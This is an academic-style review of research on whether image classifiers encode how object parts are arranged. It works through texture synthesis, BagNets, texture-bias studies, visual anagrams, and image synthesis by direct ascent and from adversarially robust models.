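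### Did the classifier supply the layout?

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), the same three authors had reached the opposite conclusion, that networks probably learn mostly local features rather than the global structure of objects. They evolved abstract patterns that an ImageNet classifier labelled with near-certainty. Many of the patterns repeated one element many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. They argued that a network that had learned global structure should have given lower scores to images with many pairs of fox ears.

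By 2016, Nguyen and colleagues thought that classifiers learn the global structure, details and context of objects after all. But the structure may have come from the average photograph used to start the search. Their images of a milk can support this objection. With centre bias alone, the search produced a can with no setting. When it started from an average image with a blurry brown surface, it produced a can on a table. Nguyen and colleagues describe the average as a general outline that the search fills in. They also suggest that it may hold faint copies of the 15 photographs it was made from, and that the search may recover one or more of them.

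The starting image only partly determines the result, however. The search often departed from the strongest outline in the average, and drew a cheeseburger and a milk can smaller than the average suggested. One test used clusters of the 1,000 validation photographs that most excited the "ostrich" unit. The validation set has only about 50 photographs per class, so most of these showed something other than ostriches. The search still produced ostriches when it started from the average of a cluster of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. The birds must have come from the network, but the setting may have come from the starting image, since a grassy plain suits ostriches as well as giraffes.

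Nguyen and colleagues report neither of two controls that would separate the contributions better. The first is to cut the average image into blocks, shuffle them and see whether the search restores the usual layout. The second is to run the same search on a network with random weights, as *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) does to check that the patterns in its synthesised images come from training.

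Better evidence comes from images made without an average photograph of the class. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) started from random images and used only simple priors, such as blurring and setting unimportant pixels to zero. Some of the resulting beetle images had structure spanning more than 100 pixels. Because none of those priors contains the shape of a beetle, the researchers inferred that the classifier stores some of that shape, and that earlier images had looked incoherent partly because the priors used to make them were too weak.

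Wei and colleagues tested position more directly by letting only part of AlexNet's final 6×6 grid influence the class score. For "monastery", the search produced domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom. They also used a prior based on patches from real photographs, but it matched patches by appearance and not by position, so the vertical order must have come from the network's weights. For "terrier", every region produced a dog's head. If a head anywhere in the image raises the terrier unit's score, the search can raise it further by adding more heads.

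The monastery result is possible even if the network doesn't detect how parts relate to one another. A unit can respond to domes near the top and doors near the bottom without detecting whether they belong to the same building. Suppose a unit in the toy network has a weight of 1 for an eye at top left, 1 for a beak at bottom right and 0 for everything else. The correct picture scores 10 and the swapped one scores 0, so the unit's output depends on the arrangement. Adding a second eye at top right leaves the score at 10, because the weight there is 0. The 2014 argument is therefore too strong as well, since a network that tolerates extra fox ears may still have learned something about where ears go.

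Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) ask again, in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, whether a network learns the whole pepper or only local parts. They now say that average images and centre bias improved coherence "somewhat". They suggest that the scattered fragments may come from changing pixels one by one, since adding another local feature is easier than coordinating a change across the whole image. They also call for more rigorous ways to evaluate the pictures.

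The survey includes one case in which a check on real data confirmed what the synthesised images suggested. Nguyen and colleagues made videos to excite the units of an activity-recognition network, and the frames looked like unrelated moments from, say, a basketball game. When they shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's top label stayed much the same.

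## Whether image classifiers depend on how parts are arranged

The shuffled basketball videos suggest a simple explanation for jumbled reconstructions. If a network gives the right label whatever the order of the parts, it may hold no arrangement for an inversion to find. The argument has four steps:

1. The parts of a photograph are enough to label it, whatever their arrangement.
2. Trained classifiers rely on the parts alone, so rearranging them hardly changes the output.
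3. The codes inside such a classifier don't record the arrangement.
4. No inversion method can recover something that the code doesn't record.

The last step is sound, as the toy network's max-pooled code showed. The other steps are claims about real networks, and each needs its own evidence. A classifier may use the arrangement of the parts even when the parts alone would be enough to classify the image, and its inner layers may contain information that does not affect its output.

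### Scrambled objects from averaged features

The evidence for the argument began with textures. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to produce new images with the same texture as a sample. A texture looks much the same everywhere, so they needed a description of it without positions. They passed the sample through the convolutional layers of VGG-19 and, for each layer, computed the Gram matrix

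G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

where F_ik is the response of channel i at position k. This is the table that Olah and colleagues later used to make their synthesised images differ. An entry is large when two features tend to occur in the same place, wherever in the picture that is.

The Gram matrix still keeps more information than sum pooling does. Suppose the toy network has a third detector, which outputs 5 wherever something is yellow.

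| Picture | Eye × yellow | Beak × yellow | Eye × beak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black eye top left, yellow beak bottom right | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| The same two parts swapped | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Yellow eye top left, black beak bottom right | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Sum pooling gives all three pictures the code (5, 5, 5). The Gram matrix records which features occur at the same position, so it distinguishes a yellow beak from a yellow eye, but it doesn't change when the eye and the beak swap places.

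To make a new image, Gatys and colleagues started from white noise and adjusted the pixels to minimise

Σ_ij (G_ij − Ĝ_ij)² / (4N²M²)

added up over the chosen layers. Here Ĝ is the new image's Gram matrix, and the layer has N channels and M positions. With all the layers up to the fourth pooling, the results were almost indistinguishable from the original textures. An ordinary ImageNet photograph, however, came out scrambled, with its local structure intact and its overall arrangement gone. Adding layers enlarged the intact regions, because deeper features have larger receptive fields. The description contained about 852,000 numbers, over five times as many as a 224×224 photograph has pixel values, so it didn't lose the arrangement for lack of room.

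Summing over positions causes the scrambling. VGG-19's convolutional layers hold the layout before that step, as the inversions in *Readout Representation* confirmed. Training has little to do with it, since *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) produced good textures from the Gram matrix of a single untrained layer, although VGG-19 with random weights failed. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), which uses the same method with slightly different layer weights, also notes that the new images keep the texture but not the spatial structure.

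The synthesised textures still kept some information about position. A yellow box near the bottom left corner of the source textures reappeared in about the same place in the synthesised ones. Gatys and colleagues found channels that responded only along the image's edges and suspected that zero padding was the cause. Islam and colleagues later studied this effect.

Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices from VGG-19's last pooling layer, which discard where the features are in the image. The correct class was among the classifier's top five predictions for 87.7% of ImageNet photographs, against 88.6% for the complete VGG-19. This is weaker evidence than it seems that labelling doesn't require the arrangement of parts, because a single feature can already contain an arrangement. VGG-19's filter sizes give that layer a receptive field of 268 pixels, which is wider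 than the whole photograph. A single channel could therefore respond to an eye above a beak, and adding up its responses over all positions would preserve that information.

### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, ruled this out by restricting the receptive field. They took the classifier ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which take no input from neighbouring cells. In these networks, called BagNets, each feature depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A BagNet turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, uses them to compute a score for every class, and averages the scores over all the patches. Even the largest patches cover only about 2% of the image, and the network never compares one patch with another.

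A BagNet using 17-pixel patches had the correct class among its top five guesses for 80.5% of photographs, about as often as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, this rose to 87.6%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) gives 70.0% for 9-pixel patches and 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. So small parts are enough to label most of ImageNet, although the best BagNet still makes about 1.7 times as many errors as ResNet-50.

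The highest-scoring patches show which details BagNets rely on. The models recognise flamingos by their beaks and confuse them with storks. They often recognise the tench, a fish that people like to hold up for the camera, by fingers against a greenish background. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle would. Synthesised class images may fill with repeated heads because each extra head likewise adds evidence for the class.

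To test whether ordinary classifiers work like BagNets, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with the Gram-matrix method and gave them to VGG-16. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the pictures much harder to recognise. The test is somewhat biased towards VGG-16, because the method chooses pixels that preserve the averaged features of a VGG network. Practitioners have also found that the method fails with ResNets and DenseNets, a related family, and nobody fully understands why.

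Brendel and Bethge also tested whether distant parts of a picture affect the score independently. Suppose that masking a bird's eye lowers the "bird" score by 3 and masking its beak lowers it by 2. If the two contribute separately, masking both lowers the score by 5. But if a unit outputs 10 only when the eye and beak are in the right relation, masking either part lowers the score by 10, and so does masking both. Brendel and Bethge masked about a quarter of each picture in spaced-out squares, one at a time and all together, and correlated the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. They interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks, so a bag of patches describes VGG-16 better than it describes those networks.

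### Texture bias

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image classifiers rely more on an object's shape or its surface texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

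The preference for texture comes largely from the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings and trained ResNet-50 on the result, it classified images by shape 81% of the time. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches, trained and tested on the same repainted images, reached a top-five accuracy of only 10.0%. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports that the standard practice of training on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the photograph, also contributes. Training ResNet-50 on central crops instead raised its share of shape answers from 19.5% to 28.4%.

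Texture bias doesn't prove that classifiers disregard how objects are put together, because the experiment compares surfaces with contours and never moves one part relative to another. Another problem is that the measure is a ratio. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, a network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that manages 80% and 20%. Shape recognition can be even lower than 8%. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose among all their classes, they named the shape in 4% of the repainted images and the texture in 21%. Kim and colleagues built a cleaner set of pictures, with separate images for shape and texture, and on their measure ResNet-50's preference for texture dropped from 0.77 to 0.49, which amounts to no preference.

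### The same pieces in two arrangements

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues directly tested whether vision models depend on how parts are arranged. They used a diffusion model to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, so that one layout shows, for example, a wolf and the other an elephant. At each step, the model predicted how to make the image more like a wolf and how to make the rearranged image more like an elephant. The researchers put the pieces of the second prediction back into the original order and added it to the first, so that the finished pieces could form either animal.

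Their configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which a network labels both pictures correctly. There are nine animals, so random guessing would score 1/81, or 1.2%. A classifier that depended only on the pieces would give both pictures the same label and score zero. These are some of the results for the 72 pairs:

| Network | Trained on | Pairs with both right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
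| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with text | 56 | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 17 | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 12 | 16.7% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labelled images | 4 | 5.5% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Labelled images | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Labelled images | 2 | 2.8% |

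General accuracy doesn't explain the differences. SigLIP and the supervised ViT-B/16 both label about 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly with their first guess, but SigLIP solves more than three times as many pairs. Training on repainted images greatly raises the share of shape answers but hardly affects the configural score.

Rearranging the pieces creates new edges where they meet, and a network might identify the animal from those edges without considering the whole picture. If so, BagNets, which use only small patches, should do well, but they score close to chance. This check isn't conclusive, because BagNets are also weaker classifiers, with first-guess accuracies between 41% and 61% on ImageNet. A better network with equally small patches might make more use of the edges.

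SigLIP, EVA-CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT are transformers, which cut an image into patches and repeatedly update each patch's code with information from the others, a process called attention. To find out how DINOv2 succeeds on the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in selected blocks of the network. The score collapsed when each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, especially if the restriction was in the middle of the network, but barely changed when each patch could draw only on patches further away. DINOv2's success therefore depends on comparing widely separated parts of the picture. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches.

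In EVA-CLIP's early layers, a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces had more similar codes than two wolves made of different pieces. In its late layers, the two wolves had the more similar codes, and sharing pieces no longer made any difference. In ResNet-50, the pieces mattered more than the animal right through to the last layer. If this pattern holds up, a late code from a network like EVA-CLIP could be better evidence of the whole animal than of its parts, the opposite of what the scattered flamingos suggest for AlexNet. However, overall similarity is a coarse measure, and the late codes may still contain the details of the pieces.

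The low scores may not mean that the classifiers are insensitive to arrangement. The images are synthetic paintings in black on a grey background, and a network that learned from photographs may fail to recognise the animal for that reason alone. ResNet-50's 60 failures are therefore hard to interpret. Its 12 successes suggest that it does use arrangement to some extent, since guessing would solve about one pair and a classifier that relied only on the pieces couldn't solve any.

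### Removing one cue at a time

A network's choice between conflicting cues may not show what it relies on in an ordinary photograph. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore suppress one cue at a time and report relative accuracy, the share of the original accuracy that remains. They suppress texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, smoothing fur and feathers but leaving most edges. They suppress shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces.

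The grid size determines which kind of shape disappears. A 3×3 grid divides a 224-pixel image into pieces about 75 pixels wide. A bird's head might fit within one piece, with the eye and beak correctly placed, but end up below the feet. Burgert and colleagues call this suppressing global shape. A 6×6 grid has pieces about 37 pixels wide, so it may cut through the head and break the outline of the beak. They call this suppressing local shape, though it also destroys the arrangement of the larger parts. Local shape is the form of a part, and a classifier can depend heavily on it without depending on where the part is.

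They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs in 16 categories:

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

(An appendix lists the figures for people and the basic ResNet-50 as plain accuracies. Both labelled over 95% of the unaltered pictures correctly, so the difference would be small.)

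Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, relative accuracy averaged 0.62 without texture and 0.24 without local shape, and 88% of the classes depended more on local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

But the two treatments aren't equally strong. In the researchers' measurements, a filter of nearly the same strength left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. This imbalance may explain some of the gap between 0.62 and 0.24. Kim and colleagues also object that the study doesn't fully account for low-level texture.

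The 6×6 result is also weak evidence about arrangement. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches cannot compare distant parts, but fewer than 3% of its possible patches fit inside a 37-pixel piece without crossing a seam. The shuffle would change nearly all of its patches, so even this network would probably lose much of its accuracy. The 3×3 shuffle is a fairer test because more than 40% of the patches remain whole. The basic ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy under that shuffle, which supports the claim that it usually doesn't need large parts to be in their original arrangement.

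Shuffling hurts CLIP even less, although closely related networks did best on the anagrams. These results are compatible because a network that can use the arrangement may not need to. In an ordinary photograph, one piece with a wolf's face may be enough to identify the animal. In an anagram, the same pieces also make up an elephant, so the network can only use their arrangement to tell which animal is shown.

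### What a code can hold without the classifier needing it

People labelled nearly all the 3×3 shuffled photographs correctly, even though they could obviously see the shuffling. Similarly, a classifier's code may contain the arrangement of an image's parts even if the classifier doesn't need it. The argument about inversion doesn't account for this possibility.

A BagNet's output can't depend on how distant patches are arranged, because it averages their scores. But the layer just before the averaging is a grid that stores each patch's features at that patch's position. Inverting that layer wouldn't require working out the arrangement separately, while inverting the averaged features would require solving something like Kato and Harada's jigsaw.

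A code without a spatial grid can also hold information that the classifier doesn't use. AlexNet computes its 1,000 class scores as weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers in the layer below. Because there are fewer scores than numbers, the code can change in at least 3,096 independent directions without altering any score. Information about how the parts are arranged could lie entirely along those directions. The scores themselves could also contain this information without affecting the label, since the lower scores can change without changing which score is highest.

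If a network gives two arrangements different labels, their codes must differ at every layer that the labels depend on. ResNet-50 solved 12 anagrams, so its last code must retain at least some information about arrangement.

Hermann and colleagues tested whether a network's features contain shape information that its classifications don't use. They froze an AlexNet trained on central crops and gave it the repainted images. Its output matched the shape in only 19.3% of them. A linear classifier trained on the features of its convolutional layers could identify the shape in 77.9% and the texture in 65.6%, where guessing would get 6.25%. So a network can rely more on texture in its classifications even when shape is easier to decode from its features. Shape in this test isn't quite the same as the arrangement of parts, because Kim and colleagues found that recognising the shape in repainted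 images correlates mainly with recognising edges, not silhouettes.

*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* provides a similar result for position. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers repeated their location test on a frozen ResNet-18 trained only to classify ImageNet. A simple readout could recover the object's location from the averaged channels, although location is of little use for classification. The test covers only the position of one object in the image, and the researchers treat the relative positions of features as a separate question. A direct test would be to train a readout on ResNet-50's frozen codes and see whether it could identify both animals in anagram pairs that ResNet-50 itself gets wrong.

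The later layers do lose some of this information. When Hermann and colleagues decoded shape from AlexNet's features, accuracy fell through the fully connected layers, where the pixel search's reconstructions had begun to show scattered flamingos. But the loss is only partial, since Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder still recovered rough positions from the last layer.

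## Getting a coherent image from a classifier without an image generator

A deep code can hold some of an image's arrangement even when a pixel search fails to recover it, so a better search might produce a coherent picture without a decoder or generator. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) obtained recognisable landscapes, buildings and flags this way from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

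CLIP turns an image and a caption into vectors of 512 numbers each, which point in similar directions when the caption fits the image. The search takes a caption, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", and changes the image to raise the cosine similarity between the two vectors. This is activation maximisation, but the same search performs inversion if the target is instead the vector of a real photograph.

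### Why separate pixels produce noise

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. Suppose that changing any one of them by 0.01 in the right direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the similarity by 0.000005. Nobody would notice such a change. But if the effects add up, changing every value this way raises the similarity by about 0.75, out of a maximum of 1. The right direction often flips from one pixel to the next, so the combined changes look like noise.

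Adversarial examples, which are photographs with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong label, exploit the same weakness. Drawing a volcano is harder because thousands of neighbouring pixels have to change together, and nothing in a search over individual pixels coordinates them. Total variation penalises the noise, while Direct Ascent Synthesis (DAS) changes which variables the search adjusts.

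### A picture made of many sizes

DAS builds the image as

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

where P_r is a colour image r pixels wide and r pixels high, with r running from 1 to 224. The resize step enlarges each component to 224×224, and tanh squashes the sum so that every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the components at once.

The gradient for one number in a coarse component is the sum of the gradients at all the pixels it covers. Take a strip of four pixels, with components of one, two and four numbers, enlarged by simple copying. With a step size of 1 and no squashing, one update does the following:

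| Gradient at the four pixels | Change from the 1-number component | From the 2-number component | From the 4-number component | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 7, 7 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 3, 3, −3, −3 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

The gradient is equally strong in all three rows, but the update brightens the whole strip seven times as fast as it builds fine stripes. A pixel search would change all three patterns at the same rate. The effect is much larger in a real image, where one number in the 7×7 component changes a block of about 32×32 pixels.

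Noise remains possible, because the 224×224 component can produce any picture by itself. With one component of every size, the search adjusts 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as the image has pixel values. But the components make broad shapes grow faster than fine patterns, and the search stops after 100 steps.

### Which ingredient produces the coherence

At each step, DAS makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each one by up to 56 pixels in both directions, adds random noise and combines the gradients. A fine pattern that works only at one exact position loses its effect when the image shifts. Fort and Whitaker also average the gradients of three CLIP models, since a pattern that exploits one model may not work on another. This helped only slightly, and they say one model is enough. Some CLIP models gave particularly bad pictures for no obvious reason.

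Fort and Whitaker compare three versions of the method. Optimising the pixels directly gave adversarial patterns. Adding the shifts, the noise and the extra models gave some structure but not a coherent picture, and adding the components gave a natural-looking one. They also report that neither the components nor the shifts and noise are sufficient alone. The comparison consists of example pictures without measurements, so it's hard to know how large or reliable each effect is.

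The shifts also affect where the subject appears. The canvas is 336 pixels wide, CLIP receives a 224-pixel window at a random position, and DAS keeps the central 224 pixels at the end. Every window includes the centre of the final picture, but only about a quarter include any given corner. This favours a subject in the middle, much as Nguyen and colleagues' centre bias did.

Fort and Whitaker also checked the pictures' power spectrum. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that repeat every two pixels, and the spectrum gives the power of the waves at each frequency. On logarithmic axes, the spectrum of their pictures had a slope of about −2, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter. Photographs typically have a similar slope, while random pixels have a flat spectrum. The slope is evidence of a natural balance between coarse and fine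 detail, but it depends little on how the parts of an image are arranged, since turning a photograph of a bird upside down doesn't change the power of any wave.

The fragments that fill synthesised class images haven't entirely gone away. Maximising the similarity to the main caption wasn't always enough to get a single subject, so for some pictures Fort and Whitaker subtracted 0.3 times the similarity to the phrase "multiple exposure", to stop several images from piling up in one. For the flags they also added 0.6 times the similarity to "cohesive single subject". These phrases work through CLIP, so CLIP has evidently learned something about the difference between one subject and several.

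Inversion is a more direct test. DAS recovered the main elements and colours of a photograph from the 512 numbers that represent it. Fort and Whitaker say it also recovered the overall layout, but they don't measure how far anything moved. Fine details varied between runs.

### Coarse shapes first in AlexNet

Ten years earlier, Singh and Namboodiri had also searched over several scales in *Laplacian Pyramids for Deep Feature Inversion* (2015). A Laplacian pyramid splits an image into a very blurred version and layers of successively finer detail. Adding these together gives back the exact image.

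Singh and Namboodiri used a six-level pyramid and began with only the coarsest level switched on. Each time the optimisation converged, they switched on the next level, until all six were on. DAS optimises every size from the start. In both methods, neighbouring pixels share their gradients. With the finer levels switched off, the image receives a blurred version of the usual gradient, so nearby pixels move in the same direction. Starting coarse enough mattered, because in reconstructions from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a two-level pyramid gave worse pictures than a six-level one.

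Reconstructions from the convolutional layers closely resembled the photographs, although parts such as eyes sometimes shifted slightly. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers were what Singh and Namboodiri call a "bag of parts", in which eyes and lips were no longer in the right positions relative to each other. The broad colours were closer to the originals than in Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures. For example, a monkey's fur kept its large brown and grey areas.

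The codes also matched more closely:

| AlexNet layer | Error, Mahendran and Vedaldi | Error, Singh and Namboodiri |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 5 | 25.7% | 11.1% |
| Fully connected 1 | 18.6% | 7.4% |
| Fully connected 2 | 17.1% | 11.1% |
| Fully connected 3 | 8.5% | 5.5% |

The two teams used different small sets of photographs, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Singh and Namboodiri credit part of the improvement to the last phase of their search, which has no smoothness penalty. The parts in their images were still scattered, even though the match was probably closer, so recovering the coarse shapes first doesn't guarantee that the parts end up in the right places. This result also weakens the explanation that Mahendran and Vedaldi's flamingos were scattered because a strong penalty favoured the wrong picture.

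### Fixing how much fine detail an image has

Each wave in an image has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. *Feature Visualization* had already searched over waves instead of pixels and boosted the broad ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues found that this method still put far too much fine detail into images synthesised from a vision transformer, a problem they had not observed with VGG (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, 2023).

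Their method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over the ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases:

I = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

Here r contains the fixed magnitudes, φ contains the adjustable phases, and F⁻¹ adds the waves together. Unlike the components in DAS, the fixed magnitudes rule out most images, including noise with too much fine detail. The search can still adjust the phases, which carry most of the information people use to recognise objects.

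Fel and colleagues tested the synthesised images on six classifiers that had not been used to make them. For images made from a ResNet, these classifiers assigned the intended label to 82–97% of MACO's images and 20–64% of the older method's. For images made from a vision transformer, the ranges were 48–84% and 25–62%.

Most of MACO's gain may depend on the random crops and noise it applies during the search. Fel and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of synthesised images with those of real photographs, with lower scores being better. MACO scored 211 with crops and noise, while the older method scored 259 with its own image transformations. Without any transformations, they scored about 325 and 313 respectively, so fixing the magnitudes gave no advantage on this measure.

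Fixing the magnitudes doesn't determine how many objects appear. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that such images often contain repeated patterns or unimportant elements, and they add a transparency mask that fades out the areas the search changed least. The crops may encourage repetition, because each covers about a quarter of the image on average and the search raises the score averaged over crops. A separate head in every crop would help raise that average.

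In a study, each of 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different areas covered and guessed which copy would excite a unit more. People guessed correctly more often with MACO's images than with the older method's images, which were not significantly better than no images.

The choice of target also matters a lot. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* used MACO to synthesise images for the units that contributed most to a prediction. ResNet-50 correctly labelled 92% of the images made from its units, but a vision transformer correctly labelled only 11% of those made from its own. The paper then synthesised images for the units of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a code so that only a few of its units are active, and the transformer's figure rose to 99%. The image prior was the same in both cases, so the poor results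 came from the choice of units.

### Pictures from a language model's first layer

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, applied DAS to Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images. They wanted to know how early in the model a word and a picture of the same thing have similar codes. Layer 1 is the first of the language model's 34 layers. A complete vision encoder turns the image into patch codes before that layer, so the result doesn't concern early visual features such as edges.

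They tested over 100 concepts at seven layers. For each concept, they subtracted the average code of 100 other words from the word's code at a given layer. DAS then searched for 600 steps for a 448×448 image whose weighted average of patch codes pointed in the same direction as this difference. GPT-5 had ten attempts to name what each image showed, usually with a hint such as "What animal is in the image?"

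With hints, GPT-5 recognised over 50% of the animal images from layer 1, along with about 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations, but almost none of the famous people or nationalities. Without hints, it recognised about 45% of the animals, 15% of the activities and almost none of the seasons. The 70% for seasons is less impressive than it looks, because guessing among four seasons would be right 25% of the time.

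Recognition almost disappeared in layers 15 and 20 and partly recovered in later layers. A second model, InternVL 3 8B, showed no such drop, and Wybitul and colleagues suspect that their objective works poorly on Gemma's middle layers. They treat all the figures as lower bounds, because the search can fail even when the word and picture codes align.

Recognition doesn't require a well-assembled object, either. Some images contained the word itself, written out, but Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many. They also note that people would not easily recognise many of the images that GPT-5 identified.

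The weighted average favoured patches that already resembled the concept and those near the centre of the image. The centre weighting began narrow and widened during the search, to encourage a single central object instead of fragments. With a plain average, recognition of animals at layer 1 fell to 35% and the images became more diffuse. This test removed both kinds of weighting together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the centre weighting. Still, it suggests that the components and shifts in DAS were not enough on their own for the best results.

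### Training the classifier to resist noise

Another approach is to keep the simple pixel search and train a network that noise can't easily fool. Adversarial training minimises

average over photographs of max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the classification error for photograph x with label y, and δ is a change no larger than ε. For each photograph, the procedure finds a small change that increases the error as much as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed photograph. The network learns not to depend on patterns that a tiny change can create, which are the same patterns that a pixel search would otherwise exploit.

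Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, inverted the layer just before the class scores in two versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. They started from one photograph and changed its pixels so that the layer's output, or code, would match that of another photograph, with no smoothness penalty. The normally trained network's codes matched closely, but the picture often still looked like the starting photograph. The picture came to resemble the target when they used the adversarially trained network, including for photographs of objects outside the training classes and for searches that started from noise.

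Engstrom and colleagues argue that their reconstructions are more faithful to the network than earlier ones because the inversion adds no image prior. The search itself uses none, but the robust training now supplies the assumption about images, and they describe robustness as a prior on the features. A good reconstruction therefore shows what information the robust network keeps, but doesn't show that an ordinary ResNet-50 keeps the same information.

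The best recent evidence about arrangement comes from *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), which inverted codes of 640 numbers from a CLIP model that had been given further adversarial training. Starting from noisy grey images, the search recovered the subjects, colours and structure of the originals, including some small text. The same search on ordinary CLIP gave uninterpretable images. Reconstructions from different starting images differed mainly by small shifts or left-right flips. In these examples, the code seems to determine how the subject fits together but not exactly where it is or which way it faces. AlexNet's flamingos, by contrast, varied in number and size as well as position.

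#### Synthesis from robust classifiers

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated images by maximising class scores instead of matching codes. Their images scored higher than those from BigGAN, an image generator, on the Inception Score (259 against 233), which rewards varied images that another classifier labels confidently. They did much worse on the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues explain the high Inception Score by noting that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which can make other classifiers confident too.

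Some of the layout came from the starting images, not the classifier. Each search started from a random image with the same average pixel values and correlations between pixels as real photographs of the class. Such an image can already contain a blue area at the top or a dark shape in the middle, like the average photographs that Nguyen and colleagues used.

In *CLIPAG* (2023), Ganz and Elad extended the approach to captions by adversarially training CLIP's image network. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) reports that the resulting pictures can look good but are often unrealistic, and that they depend heavily on scoring many altered views of the image at once. Robust training evidently reduces the noise, but other techniques are still needed.

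Robustness also doesn't give a network the same categories as people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used BigGAN to make 1,008 images that pairs of robust classifiers labelled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time on the images where it was made to disagree with another. The average had to be 50%, because every answer agrees with exactly one classifier in the pair. The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative. They agreed with individual people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A network can therefore produce recognisable reconstructions and still draw the boundaries between categories quite differently from people.

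### What the components can and cannot supply

As Fort and Whitaker say, the components in DAS are also an image prior. They favour broad areas of colour and gradual changes, and may favour one large shape over many small ones. The method therefore accounts for some of the smooth layout in the pictures, and probably some of the natural-looking spectrum.

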